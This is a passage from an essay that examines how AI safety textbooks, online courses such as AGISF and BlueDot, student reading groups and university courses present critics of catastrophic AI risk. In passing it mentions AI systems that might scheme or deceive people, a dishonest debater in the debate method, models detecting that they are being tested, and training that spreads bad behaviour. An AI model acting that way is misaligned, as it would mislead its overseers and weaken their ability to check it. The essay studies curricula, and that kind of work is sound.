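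Present harms come up in the opening chapter too. One example is a program that American hospitals used to find patients who needed extra care. It estimated need from past spending, and because less money had been spent on Black patients with the same needs, it identified fewer than half of the Black patients it should have (p. 39). Hendrycks explains this clearly, but he uses it to illustrate how systems exploit a badly chosen target. It appears between a story about a bounty on rat tails and one about a computer playing a boat-racing game, and the discussion ends with a powerful agent that pursues a flawed objective without regard for human life. Similarly, he writes that autonomous weapons are not necessarily a catastrophe in themselves but "may serve as an on-ramp to catastrophes" (p. 14).

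Researchers who want to unite the two fields might approve, since the same mechanism may produce both kinds of harm. Bender and Hanna would see their complaint confirmed, because the sick patients matter here mainly as a warning about something else.

Hendrycks accepts some of the present-harms critics' four claims more than others. He largely accepts the fourth, that safety depends on more than the technology. His book has a chapter on accidents in complex organizations and index entries for "technosolutionism" and "safetywashing". On the question of who gains, he strongly criticizes corporate power, but in the passages on power he treats it as a danger that AI will increase, not as a reason to doubt what companies say about AI. The opening chapter's references include two works that give great weight to the distant future, Toby Ord's *The Precipice* and a dissertation by Nick Beckstead,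 but not Gebru and Torres's attack on that way of thinking.

Hendrycks responds to the remaining claim, about distraction, in the introduction with the phrase "already well-addressed by others". He is right if he means that other authors have written good books about present harms, one of which he cites, but the critics would disagree if he means that anyone has dealt with the harms themselves. Either way, he decides the question of priorities in two sentences and doesn't give the opposing answer, which is in Crawford's book.

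### The online edition

In July 2026, the online contents page of *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* listed the same eight chapters as the printed book and added appendices on normative ethics, reinforcement learning, game theory and other technical subjects. None of the headings referred to critics, the normal-technology view or disagreement about the size of the risk. The page wouldn't show smaller changes within a section, but it would list a new section on any of these topics.

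### The AI Safety Atlas

*AI Safety Atlas* (Grey, Segerie and colleagues, 2024), which received funding from Open Philanthropy, covers similar ground in nine chapters. In September 2025, its overview opened with a long quotation from Geoffrey Hinton, the only person it quoted. Hinton says he can't see a path that guarantees safety and thinks it might be sensible to stop developing these systems. The overview ended by inviting readers to help work on the problem through research, policy or advocacy.

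The first chapter is about why AI might keep becoming more general and capable. According to the overview, it covers the gains from scaling, scenarios for how suddenly AI might take off, and expert opinions on timelines, and it should leave readers able to "critically evaluate many of the claims about AI progress". That is a good aim, and skeptics about capability such as Marcus fit naturally in this chapter. Narayanan and Kapoor fit much less well, because their objection concerns the step from capability to power, which even an excellent chapter on scaling would not address.

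The second chapter asks what can go wrong "if AI keeps becoming more capable". The conditional wording is fair because AI may not keep improving, but the question draws attention away from harms that existing systems already cause. Grey and colleagues divide risks into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks, the last of which arise when AI interacts with other complex systems. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz could find the third category useful. Wage theft could also fit there, although the overview mentions neither wage theft nor bias.

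In the third chapter, on strategies, Grey and colleagues say that no single solution may be enough and that many safeguards might have to work together. This closely resembles the third, layered version of "we can switch it off". Like Hendrycks's book, the chapter presents the layers without the optimism.

Optimists about current models would care most about the seventh chapter, on generalization. Readers should finish it understanding "how and why capable AI systems might scheme", and the overview promises no matching account of why they might not. But the chapter also covers loss landscapes, which describe how a network's errors change with its weights and so which solutions training is likely to find. Hubinger and Belrose's disagreement about counting was over that last question. It would be hard to explain the subject properly without including some material that supports the optimists,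 even if the chapter doesn't name them.

The later chapters cover, in order, specifying goals, generalization, the oversight of very capable systems, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. This order is close to that of AGISF's alignment course, though the overview gives no history of the book. A curriculum that covers technical problems one at a time, with ways to solve each, can easily include people who propose different solutions. It has no chapter for people who doubt that the problem is serious or that it should come first, so an editor would have to make a deliberate effort to include them.

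### Both books against the six tests

In the table, page numbers refer to the print edition of Hendrycks's book, and quotations in the lower half come from the Atlas's overview. An overview leaves out most of a book, so an objection missing from it may well appear in a chapter. The lower half therefore shows only what readers are told to expect from the Atlas, which isn't enough to judge the whole book.

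| Book and test | Skeptics | Optimists about current models | Present-harms critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks: presence | Partial: "some skeptics", unnamed (p. 109) | Very slight: one sentence on monitoring (p. 45) | Partial: Crawford, cited for harms he sets aside (p. xvi) |
| Hendrycks: own words | None in the section on speed (pp. 107–110) | Only Barak's endorsement (front matter) | None where he sets priorities (p. xvi) |
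| Hendrycks: placement | Chapter 2, under "Obstacles to HLAI" (p. 109) | Opening chapter, in passing (p. 45) | Introduction (p. xvi); fairness starts on p. 292 |
| Hendrycks: strength | Mixed: good on data and money, silent on adoption (pp. 107–110) | Weak: "not an infallible solution" (p. 45) | Weak on priorities (p. xvi), strong on concentrated power (p. 12) |
| Hendrycks: last word | His: "AI can be dangerous long before HLAI is achieved" (p. 110) | His: disempowerment "would be a catastrophe" (p. 45) | His: "we focus on novel risks" (p. xvi) |
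| Hendrycks: currency | Reasonable for 2024: a survey from 2023 (p. 108) | Poor: no Belrose or Pope in the references (pp. 497–528) | Mixed: Crawford (p. 497), but no Gebru and Torres |
| Atlas: presence | None named; "expert opinions on timelines" | None named; "might scheme, deceive" | None named; "misuse", "misalignment", "systemic risks" |
| Atlas: own words | None; Hinton: "I can't see a path that guarantees safety" | None; only Hinton, as for skeptics | None; only Hinton, as for skeptics |
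| Atlas: placement | Likeliest place: chapter 1, "claims about AI progress" | Likeliest place: chapter 7, "loss landscapes" | Likeliest place: chapter 2, "socio-technical systems" |
| Atlas: strength | No objection stated; "steady gains in both capabilities and generality" | No objection stated; "limitations of these approaches" | No objection stated; "competitive pressures creating race dynamics" |
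| Atlas: last word | The book's: "Every new mind working on these problems" helps | The same closing appeal | The same closing appeal |
| Atlas: currency | No mention of the 2025 essay; newest quotation is "Hinton, 2024" | No critic to date; "Hinton, 2024" | No critic to date; "Hinton, 2024" |

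## How have online courses and student reading groups presented them since 2021?

The designer of a reading course mostly chooses other people's texts, whereas a textbook author writes most of what readers see. To include a critic's own words, a designer only has to add a link, which takes up perhaps twenty minutes of participants' time. Designers can also revise the reading list before each new round, so the dated versions of a course show what they added, moved and dropped.

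### AGISF in 2021 and 2022

Richard Ngo designed the AGISF readings for an online program run by EA Cambridge, an effective altruism group. In his October 2021 announcement, *AGI safety fundamentals curriculum and application*, he reported about 150 participants and 25 facilitators in the latest round. Groups of four to six people met weekly for 90 minutes. The course covered the arguments behind the field in its first half and technical solutions in its second, so critics of those arguments would belong in the first half.

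None of the core readings in that version argues against the catastrophic-risk case. In week 2, participants read Bostrom on why AIs with almost any goal would seek resources. In week 3, they read two accounts of how a catastrophe might happen. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon expect AI progress to speed up dramatically at some point, while the safety researcher Paul Christiano describes failures that could happen without such a speed-up. Participants would have learned that experts disagree about how a catastrophe might happen, but not that some experts doubt there will be one.

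Ngo, in *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum*, an archived version from 2022, also lists optional readings, exercises and discussion prompts. The core readings again include no critic. In two of the seven main weeks, some optional readings dispute part of the case:

- Week 1: a paper by Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser on how much longer growing computing power can drive AI progress, and a survey of AI experts.
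- Week 3: an essay in which Christiano argues that progress will accelerate continuously and not in a sudden explosion, an overview of his debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky on that question, his reply to Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect disaster, and a paper on economic history by the economist Robin Hanson.

Christiano and Hanson are hardly skeptics. Hanson predicts in his paper that the economy will double every few weeks. Ngo's comments also make the disagreements look smaller. He writes of Christiano and Yudkowsky that there is "less distance between these positions than there may seem", and that Hanson's paper supports the broader claim that progress will speed up far more than almost anyone expects. Both comments are fair, but a newcomer could easily conclude from them that the only open question is how abrupt the acceleration will be. Ngo estimates that the four optional readings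 for week 3 take 145 minutes, compared with 100 minutes for all the core readings that week, so most participants probably skipped the optional ones.

Some of the omissions are excusable, because Belrose, Pope and Turner had not yet published their criticisms and Grace's counterarguments came out only in 2022. But Zador and LeCun's article was already three years old, and it would have led participants to LeCun's exchange with Russell. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz had also published their argument about the meaning of "safe" in 2021. Their paper might fit better in the parallel governance course that Ngo recommends to readers who want more on policy, though it is also about what engineers should do.

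Ngo does include criticism of proposed solutions in the core readings. In week 5, participants read about debate, a method in which two AI systems argue and a human judges which is right. They then read Beth Barnes and Christiano on a serious problem with debate: a dishonest debater can build an argument with too many parts for anyone to check. In week 4, they read Christiano on why working out what humans value is likely to remain hard. These are good choices, but the core readings include no criticism of the claim that AI is dangerous, so nearly every doubt participants encounter makes the situation look more dangerous.

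### Will AI have goals at all?

Grace argues, in part, that we don't know how strongly future AI systems will pursue goals. Readings on this question moved several times between the required and optional lists. An undated *Technical AI Safety Reading List*, adapted by another group from the Cambridge syllabus, requires the essay "Will humans build goal-directed agents?" in week 2. Its optional readings include "Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behaviour" and a summary of a report by Eric Drexler, who suggests that advanced AI might consist of many services for particular tasks rather than a single agent.

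By October 2021, Ngo had made the first essay optional. After a comment from a participant, he added part of a report by Joe Carlsmith to the core readings to cover the question, saying that it was hard to find a satisfactory text. In the 2022 version, Carlsmith's report was optional too, and that week's core readings were Bostrom's chapter, a paper by Ngo, and two papers on how training can produce the wrong behavior. Ngo may well have thought these were better texts. But after his changes, a participant who did only the required reading would learn why goals might go wrong without reading a text devoted to whether AI will have goals of the dangerous kind.

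### Objections without authors

The exercises and prompts in the 2022 version include more of the critics' thinking than the readings do. In one exercise, participants consider what stops companies from behaving catastrophically and which of those restraints would also apply to AI. Grace makes a similar point when she says the basic argument would also imply disaster from corporations. In a week 4 exercise, participants explain why learning from human feedback "ever" works in practice, given a theoretical argument that it should not, a question Belrose and Pope might also raise. Ngo also explains in a note that a trained system doesn't use its reward while it works, so its motives may differ from what the reward measured. Turner made much the same correction in 2024. For the final project, Ngo suggests that participants might review the evidence on whether to work on alignment at all.

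The most direct invitation to skeptics is the last of the five discussion prompts for week 1, which is about the most plausible ways the hypothesis that people will eventually build AGI with transformative effects could be false. This is a good question, but Ngo tells participants they don't need to think about the prompts beforehand. A group of beginners therefore had to come up with the skeptics' case during the session, helped by a facilitator who might not know it. They could easily have stopped at something like "we can switch it off" and believed they had considered the objections.

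Ngo fully states one objection to the idea of AGI. He writes that "some have argued" that general intelligence is a meaningless concept because of the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no learning method beats the others when averaged over every possible problem. He replies that general intelligence only has to work on problems that are plausible in a universe like ours. In the exercise, participants look for three ways in which those problems are narrower than the set of all possible problems. His reply is right, but participants practice defending it against an objection that Narayanan and Kapoor, Marcus, and Grace don't rely on.

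*Artificial General Intelligence Safety Fundamentals Notes* (2023), one participant's notes on part of the course, compares two worldviews. The "engineering" worldview starts from the failures of current systems, and the "philosophy" worldview starts from thought experiments about very advanced ones. According to the notes, both sides accept that misaligned objectives are an important problem that is likely to get worse. The debate is therefore among people who already agree that the problem matters, though a reader could mistake it for one between skeptics and believers.

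### What BlueDot learned in 2024

BlueDot, which grew out of EA Cambridge, was running the course by early 2023. Reynolds says it took about 30 hours over eight weeks (*AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*). A year later, Jones reviewed the latest round in detail for BlueDot (*Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, 2024).

Jones found that optional readings rarely had more than 20 readers, excluding texts that had once been core or that an exercise referred to. He allowed that these readers might be the most engaged participants, and that others might read a text without marking it as read. Even so, a course that puts all its critics on the optional list can pass the tests of presence and own words while hardly anyone reads them. Jones sensibly concluded that BlueDot should put most of its effort into the core readings. For the same reason, one short core reading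 by a critic would do more to get critics read than a long optional list.

Jones also thought that discussions of a proposal for making AI safe were more productive when they started by asking "how could you improve" it than when they started by asking only why it might be insufficient for safety, or whether it would be useful. He gives no figures for this, and he was not writing about discussions of the case for catastrophic risk.

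A prompt to improve a proposal is awkward for skeptics who don't think the proposal is worth improving. If a group is discussing debate between AI systems, for example, a safety researcher can suggest better rules, and Narayanan and Kapoor might suggest giving both systems less access to the outside world. But someone who thinks such capable systems are decades away has no improvement to offer, and neither does a present-harms critic who thinks the money should go elsewhere. A facilitator who follows the prompt closely may treat both objections as off topic.

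The prompts that Jones found less productive, such as "Why might this technique be insufficient for safety?", also encourage participants to look for reasons to be pessimistic, so an optimist would welcome dropping them. Asking for improvements suits Barak's engineering approach. The finding could even help skeptics if facilitators asked groups to improve skeptics' objections too. For example, a group could read Zador and LeCun's argument that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate, and then try to improve it until Russell's coffee robot example no longer refutes it. Participants would learn more from this than from listing the article's flaws.

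In some activities, participants voted on statements about AI. Jones reported that they agreed "probably too much", and BlueDot tried different statements to get livelier discussions. BlueDot tells applicants that the course is for people interested in technical AI safety work, so the agreement is not surprising. More provocative statements may divide a group, but they give nobody a reason to change sides. A text by someone who disagrees would explain the reasons for that position.

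### AGI Strategy in 2026

BlueDot's current introductory course, AGI Strategy, changed a good deal during 2026. The lessons in the table's spring column come from the contents BlueDot displayed on March 12 (unit 1) and April 2 (units 2 to 4). The right-hand column summarizes the lessons BlueDot listed on September 27, without times. Unit 5, on starting to contribute, hardly changed.

| Unit | Spring 2026 | September 2026 |
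|---|---|---|
| 1 | Imagining a better future (55 min); What future do you want? (20 min); Steering the race to AGI (45 min); The characters (10 min) | The stakes; the future participants want; why competitors struggle to coordinate; "Responding to the Hugging Face incident" |
| 2 | Technical trends driving AI progress (30 min); Intelligence Explosion (65 min); Will AI progress accelerate even faster? (80 min) | Causes of AI progress; abilities of more capable systems; ways progress might speed up |
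| 3 | Map the threat landscape (55 min); Prioritising threat pathways (35 min); options on power concentration (50 min), gradual disempowerment (85 min), catastrophic pandemics (45 min) and critical infrastructure collapse (85 min) | Overview of routes to harm; loss of control; authoritarianism; biological misuse; combining the arguments |
| 4 | What might success look like? (5 min); Building defences (20 min); layers on preventing dangerous training (30 min), constraining dangerous capabilities (50 min) and withstanding dangerous actions (30 min) | Introduction to the strategy; the technical problem; following the transition; pacing and other strategies; "Examining the objections"; participants' own assessment |

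No lesson title in the spring mentions objections or critics. Unit 2 took just under three hours, nearly two and a half of them on lessons about an intelligence explosion and whether progress will accelerate. Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about self-improving AI would fit those lessons, but the contents list doesn't show which texts participants read. The unit on defenses included a lesson on withstanding dangerous AI actions, which sounds like the resilience Narayanan and Kapoor favor. It also included one on preventing dangerous training, which they would like much less if that means restricting who can build powerful models.

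By September, unit 4 included a lesson called "Examining the objections". It is the second-to-last lesson of the unit, after three units on the race to AGI, the causes of progress and the ways AI could do harm. The contents list gives the lesson's title but not its readings, so it doesn't show which objections the lesson covers, who states them or who answers them. A reader would need to see the lesson itself to judge whether the objectors speak in their own words, how strong and current their arguments are, and who gets the last word.

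There is a good case for this order, since people can't judge objections to an argument they haven't heard, though at least some objections arguably belong earlier. Skeptics who think AI will spread slowly dispute the material in unit 2, but participants don't hear from them until unit 4, after spending a whole unit considering the harms that fast progress might do. BlueDot at least follows the objections with a lesson in which participants assess the situation for themselves, and only then asks them to start contributing.

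The other new lesson, "Responding to the Hugging Face incident", comes at the end of unit 1. BlueDot added it within eleven weeks of the mid-July attack, faster than most textbooks could have. An online course that can be updated this quickly has little excuse for relying on an old version of a critic's view, since its designers could just as easily add an essay that Narayanan and Kapoor published this year.

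Applicants see a separate page before any of these lessons. There, under the heading "What leaders are saying", BlueDot quotes four public figures:

- Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, who warns against underestimating the real threats from AI.
- Sundar Pichai of Google, who calls AI more profound than fire or electricity and says that humanity could lose control of it.
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who expects that AI could surpass almost all humans at almost everything shortly after 2027.
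- David Sacks, whom BlueDot identifies as the White House AI and crypto czar, and who calls AGI "a potential successor species".

Sacks is the most interesting choice because he says in the same quotation that he favors accelerating technological progress, which gives his worry about AGI more weight than a campaigner's would have. But all four quotations support the view that AI is extremely powerful or dangerous, and none comes from a skeptic, an optimist about current models or a present-harms critic. An advertisement needn't meet the standards of a reading list, but people who arrive through this page will first see AI compared with electricity by an executive who thinks the comparison understates AI's importance. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same comparison to explain why AI's effects will take decades.

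### How one list becomes many

Student groups often start from someone else's curriculum. The Centre for Effective Altruism had a page of suggested curricula, last updated in October 2023, that listed Ngo's alignment course first. It included a version for groups that prefer to do all the reading during a two-hour weekly session. *AI writeup part 1*, by Sophia, describes a semester of readings and discussions at the University of Virginia based mainly on the 2022 AGISF curriculum.

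It is sensible for organizers to borrow Ngo's list, because they are usually students busy with their degrees, and the list is carefully chosen on the subjects it covers. But they also inherit its omissions. Ngo may have left out a particular critic in 2022 for a reason, such as a lack of space or of a good short text. An organizer who copies the list three years later leaves out the same critic without having considered whether to include them.

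The first two weeks of an anonymous group's *Spring 2025, 8 Week Curriculum* (2025) cover misleading rewards and then goals. Eight of their eleven core readings were already on Ngo's 2022 list, as core or optional readings. Some are well-known texts that any organizer might choose, so the overlap doesn't prove direct copying. The organizers also added newer work, including experiments on language models that mislead people. But the core readings in their week on the "current trajectory and risk stories" are about trends, AI that speeds up AI research, and how the world might stumble into catastrophe, and none is by a skeptic. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay came out that same spring, so its absence is understandable, but Grace's counterarguments and Belrose and Pope's essays had been available for at least a year.

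The treatment of Turner in that list is odder. Ngo's 2022 version includes Turner's work on power-seeking as an optional reading, because he and his colleagues had proved theorems that seemed to support Bostrom's argument. The spring 2025 list includes a talk on the same work, again as optional. By then Turner had published "Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong", but the list includes only his earlier work for the side he had since criticized. There's no reason to think the organizers did this deliberately, but the list is badly out of date on Turner's views, and adding one link would correct it.

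The *Technical AI Safety Reading List*, a copy of Ngo's course, still requires a critic's essay on whether humans will build goal-directed agents, which Ngo had moved to the optional readings by October 2021. In that respect, students who used the copy got a fairer course than those who used Ngo's later version.

Since so many reading lists derive from the same earlier list, their agreement is weak evidence about what the field considers essential. A newcomer who finds Bostrom and Christiano on several lists, and LeCun on none, may be seeing the result of a single choice Ngo made several years ago.

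The MIT student group MAIA runs a program called *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), the same name as BlueDot's old course. The weekly topics in the spring 2026 version run from AI trends through reward misspecification, deception and threat models to oversight, interpretability, governance and careers. Most of this outline resembles the 2022 version of BlueDot's course. For the summer, MAIA updated several technical topics, adding, for example, models' ability to detect that they are being tested. Neither MAIA version has a topic on objections to the catastrophic-risk case. MAIA lists topics but not readings, so a critic could still appear in the weeks on trends or governance.

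MAIA assigns no work outside its weekly meetings, so the difference between core and optional reading, which matters so much in Jones's figures, is less important there. If the organizers included a critic in a session, everyone present would have to deal with the argument. But time is very short, and each text they add pushes out another.

### A critic in the last week

One reading group, CAIAC, assigns Narayanan and Kapoor's essay itself, and a participant published notes on it in *CAIAC Papers Week 8* in late 2025. The group spent its first two weeks on why alignment is hard, the third on the current trajectory of AI, and the next four on technical work. It covered the essay in the eighth and last week, along with a text about careers in alignment.

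The participant accurately reports that high exam scores are weak evidence of practical usefulness, and that institutions and regulation slow the use of AI. But the notes present the essay's core thesis as a claim about capability, namely that shortages of data, demands for reliability and the complexity of tasks may keep AI well below AGI for decades.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor instead expect capabilities to keep growing and the delays to come from products and organizations. The version in the notes is easier to refute, because one impressive new model would be strong evidence against it.

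The participant also says the essay compares AI to nuclear power, nanotechnology and quantum computing, then objects that this may be the wrong comparison because none of them could improve itself. Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument about slow diffusion on electricity, computers and the internet. They mention nuclear power when discussing arms races, to point out that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not power stations. The objection about self-improvement is serious and would apply to electricity too. But a reader of the notes would think the essay compares AI with technologies that have mostly disappointed people, rather than with ones that had far-reaching effects.

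Another objection is that ChatGPT gained 100 million users in two months, a sign of huge economic pressure to build more capable systems. Narayanan and Kapoor had already partly answered this by distinguishing how many people use a product from how much they use it, a distinction the notes don't mention.

The notes also contain better objections. The participant writes that slow adoption is no protection if the first AGI is misaligned, because the danger begins when the system exists. The attack on Hugging Face during a test the following summer gives this objection some support. The participant also points out that a hospital needs a system that works nearly every time, while a system trying to take over needs to succeed only once.

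Narayanan and Kapoor would naturally respond that a system with very little access has few chances to try. That response depends on their argument for limiting the power of capable systems. The summary omits almost all of this argument, so the participant's objections go unanswered.

These are one participant's notes, and the discussion itself may have been much better. Still, they show that assigning critics in their own words doesn't guarantee that students will understand them. The participant says that week 3 had shown "we're running out of time", so it would be natural to read Narayanan and Kapoor's essay afterward as a rival forecast of when AGI will arrive, and most of the summary treats it as one. If the group had read the essay in week 3, alongside the forecasts, participants could have asked what Narayanan and Kapoor think has to happen between a new capability and a catastrophe.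 They would also have had the essay's argument for layered safeguards in mind during the later weeks on control and evaluation, where it is most useful.

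## How do university courses present them?

University students who enroll in a course on AI safety haven't necessarily decided to work on the problem, and their instructors can grade them on the reading. Stanford (2025) announces a weekly quiz on the required texts for CS120, an introductory course, so most of the class will probably read any critic whose work is assigned.

The courses below have public syllabi and very different designs. They can show how each design affects the way a course presents a critic's argument, but not how common each design is.

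### Harvard's first week

Boaz Barak, who is optimistic about measuring and reducing bad behavior in AI, taught Harvard's first AI safety course, CS 2881R, in fall 2025. While planning it, he posted *Call for suggestions* on an online forum. He listed bias and surveillance among the ways AI could go wrong, along with misalignment and loss of control, and said he wanted 80 percent of the course to be technical. Forum users recommended many readings on scheming and on how suddenly AI might take off. Nobody there recommended Narayanan and Kapoor's essay by name, so the idea of assigning it apparently didn't come from the forum.

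Barak told prospective students in his *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025) that there is "significant disagreement" about how much AI will change the world and whether the change will be for the better. In an appendix, he reproduced nine scenarios for the next decade that OpenAI's o3 model summarized for him. The one closest to a skeptic's view is stagnation, in which AI capabilities "hit a hard ceiling", and Marcus might recognize some of his own view in it. None of the nine describes the future Narayanan and Kapoor expect, in which capabilities keep growing but their effects take decades.

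Barak corrected this in the first week by assigning *AI as Normal Technology* itself, together with *AI 2027* and a paper by METR that measures AI progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Jay Chooi, Natalia Siwek and Atticus Wang, three students in the course, published notes on the readings, the discussion and the lecture.

The essay passes five of the six tests easily. It is required reading in the first week, so students read the normal-technology view in its authors' own words. The essay was then five months old, and its authors treat it as their main statement of the view. The notes are also mostly accurate. Chooi and colleagues write that AI spreads slowly "regardless of the pace of AI development", the point the CAIAC participant missed. They also report the essay's case for human oversight and resilience.

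The essay does worse on the last word. Chooi and colleagues record three criticisms of it:

- Organizations that want to save time and money may let AI make more of the important decisions.
- The weakness of today's benchmarks doesn't rule out that AI will eventually manage many activities well.
- AI differs from electricity and the internet because it can help to improve itself. The students attribute this criticism, which they call "fairly strong", to the authors of *AI 2027*.

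They record no answer to any of the three. They then list four objections to *AI 2027* and give an answer to each. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, answers the last one. A student had asked why he doesn't put chip export controls first, since an arms race causes so much of the danger in his story. He replied that the United States would squander even a two-year lead over China, because it would probably let China steal the model's weights and would speed up when it could have paused.

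Another of the four objections is that the scenario's timeline is too short because people adopt new technology slowly, which is close to the essay's own argument. Wang answers that the disaster in *AI 2027* comes from competition and from AI that companies may use only inside their laboratories, so it doesn't depend on public adoption. This is a good answer, and the attack on Hugging Face later gave it some support. But Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a company can also limit what a system can access inside a laboratory. The students had just summarized the essay's argument about control, yet nobody in the notes applies it here.

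The imbalance has an innocent explanation. Kokotajlo was available to answer a question, and there is no sign that anyone put one to Narayanan or Kapoor. Class notes also omit much of what people say. Still, a student who relied on them would think that *AI 2027* had withstood its objections and Narayanan and Kapoor's essay had not. Barak could easily correct this by assigning Narayanan and Kapoor's guide, in which they say their framework would hold even if AI began to improve itself. He could also assign their joint statement with the *AI 2027* team, available since November 2025, which would give both sides a final say.

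METR's paper may have added to the imbalance. According to the notes, it found that the length of tasks AI can handle had doubled every seven months since 2019. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept that result, but a student who reads their essay as a prediction that AI will be weak would see two texts opposing it.

Barak, who ran the course, helped to prevent that misreading in his lecture. He drew the essay's central distinction, between defining AGI by what a system can do and defining it by its effect on the world, and said the two milestones could be many years apart. His example was the electric car, which was first mass-produced by a company in 1996 but took another 20 years to reach a significant number of drivers.

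Barak also gave students a reason to doubt that the gap will be long. He argued that once AI can do a task, its price falls extremely fast, so people and machines are unlikely to compete for long at similar cost. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that price isn't the main obstacle in a hospital or a court. Barak's point is harder to dismiss for an office that already buys software by the month.

### The other twelve lectures

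*CS 2881R*, Barak's (2025) course page, lists an October lecture on recursive self-improvement, the subject of the strongest criticism of the essay in week 1. The lecture has four required readings. Researcher Tom Davidson wrote two of them, one with co-authors, on how fast AI might take off and on types of intelligence explosion. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, wrote the other two. The page also lists an essay called "The Case Against the Singularity", which is not required.

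On the course website, Barak also linked to an April 2025 debate between Narayanan and the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra. It would have been an excellent required text for October, because Narayanan has to answer a well-informed opponent.

Students had less need of a reading by an optimist about current models because their lecturer, Barak, was one. In the first lecture he told them that, so far, more capable models seem to be easier to align, though he said stronger models might fail more catastrophically. Mill would approve of students hearing this view from someone who believes it. But Barak makes only part of the optimists' case. For the week on scheming, he listed Carlsmith's report, which discusses the counting argument, but not Belrose and Pope's reply to that argument. His two guests that week came from Redwood Research and Apollo Research, groups that study how models might deceive people.

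The students also produced some evidence for optimism. To apply, they had to repeat a version of Betley and colleagues' experiment, in which bad behavior spread beyond the subject of the training. One student, Valerio Pepe, then tested whether good behavior spreads too. He trained a small model on 6,000 careful answers to questions about medical ethics, and its alignment score on environmental policy rose from 77.6 to 82.4. This is weak evidence, because the gain was modest and another copy of the same small model did the scoring. Still, a class that runs both experiments learns that either good or bad behavior can spread, and few readings would teach that as well.

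Critics focused on present harms are nearly absent from Barak's course. Surveillance shares a lecture with military uses of AI, and other lectures cover economic effects and people's emotional reliance on chatbots. Bias, which Barak had meant to cover, has no lecture. The listed readings include nothing by Bender, Hanna, Gebru or Torres. Barak hadn't yet chosen the readings for some late weeks when he posted the schedule, so those weeks may have included a critic.

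The guest speakers don't supply the missing perspectives. Eight of the ten on the schedule worked for AI companies: four at OpenAI, three at Anthropic and one at Google DeepMind. The lecturer on jobs and inequality was OpenAI's chief economist.

On the course page, Barak discloses his job at OpenAI as a potential conflict of interest, tells students whom to contact if it bothers them, and says he would be glad to see graduates work for OpenAI's competitors. A month into the course, he wrote in *Learnings from AI safety course so far* (Barak, 2025) that he found it easier to get speakers from OpenAI and wasn't yet sure how well he was handling the problem. When a reader expressed surprise, he listed seven speakers from elsewhere.

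This is better disclosure than most courses offer, but it addresses only one kind of bias. Inviting people from Anthropic and Google protects students from a course that favors OpenAI, but does much less to protect them from one that favors AI companies in general, which worries critics who think talk of superintelligence serves the industry. Barak said he would hear from the students in the end. In Harvard's official evaluation (2025), the course scored 4.43 out of 5 overall, compared with 3.99 for the department. Students clearly liked the course, but we can't tell from the score whether they noticed who was missing.

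Barak is teaching the course again this fall. Two academic economists, Erik Brynjolfsson and Chad Jones, gave the economics lecture on October 1, according to Barak's notes (2026). That is an improvement on a lecture by OpenAI's own economist, regardless of their views on the speed of change. Other universities may copy the course. The head teaching assistant wrote *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard’s first AI safety course* to help them do so, but any that use the 2025 schedule unchanged will have the same gap on present harms.

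### Paired readings

Barak's first week follows the simplest of four patterns, pairing a critic's text with one the critic disagrees with. The Stanford course *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Persily, Reich and colleagues, 2025) starts the same way. For the first lecture, students must read *AI 2027*, Narayanan and Kapoor's essay and "Unresolved Debates about the Future of AI" by the policy researcher Helen Toner. The three readings total 132 pages, including 71 for *AI 2027* and 41 for Narayanan and Kapoor's essay.

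Toner's text is a useful addition because two opposed texts can leave students thinking they must pick one, and someone who maps the debate can show them which disagreements matter. Persily and colleagues also expect students to arrive with a view on whether each text's arguments are good and whether an alternative is better, which suits a class that reads opponents together.

The instructors return to the subject in the last lecture, where they describe the normal-technology view as "neither apocalyptic nor revolutionary, but powerful and socially embedded". This makes the view sound like a sensible middle between two extremes, but it understates the change Narayanan and Kapoor expect, since they compare AI with electricity, which was revolutionary by most standards. Law students may miss any correction, because the last two classes fall in their reading period, when they don't have to attend.

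Narayanan also appears in the fourth lecture, on discrimination, as a co-author of the fairness textbook that Hendrycks cites. Stanford students therefore meet him as both an expert on a present harm and a skeptic about catastrophe, whereas Hendrycks's references show him only as the expert. The course covers other present harms thoroughly, with readings on civil rights law, privacy, labor and the energy data centers use. Judging by the authors it names, however, it does not assign Bender and Hanna's or Gebru and Torres's argument that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from these harms.

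At the University of Sussex, the philosopher Dan Williams teaches an undergraduate course called *Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence*. In weeks 4 and 5, students consider whether AI is an unprecedented existential risk or "simply another technology in human history". Williams also recorded a podcast episode in September 2025 about whether AI is a normal technology or a superintelligent alien species.

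The contrast is easy for beginners to grasp, and it gives the skeptic equal prominence, which no version of AGISF did. But the word "simply" makes the skeptic's view sound duller than it is. The question also leaves out anyone who rejects both answers. Belrose and Pope think AI may be profoundly different and still fairly safe. Bender and Hanna think it is neither an alien species nor a normal technology worth celebrating. Williams devotes later weeks to democracy, information and the economy, where present harms would naturally come up, but the class debates how dangerous AI is before then.

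### A week for the critics

In the second pattern, an instructor sets aside a session for objections. Princeton's 2023 seminar on longtermism, the view that we should give great weight to the distant future, included a session called "Longtermism: for and against". Adam Elga and a colleague taught the seminar with a course development grant from Open Philanthropy, and published the reading list in *New Princeton course on longtermism* (2023). For that session, students read Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill's case for longtermism and part of a paper by Emma Curran on the complaints that future people could make against us. The next two weeks covered problems for the view, such as whether tiny chances of enormous benefits should outweigh everything else, and whether anyone can foresee the distant effects of an action.

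The course gives AI much less of this treatment. In its one week on AI, the tenth of eleven, students read two texts by Carlsmith on power-seeking AI and the essay by Lazar, Howard and Narayanan that questions whether avoiding extinction from AI is an urgent priority. Narayanan's work was therefore required reading at Princeton two years before the essay that made him the best-known skeptic. The course passes the tests of presence, own words and placement that week.

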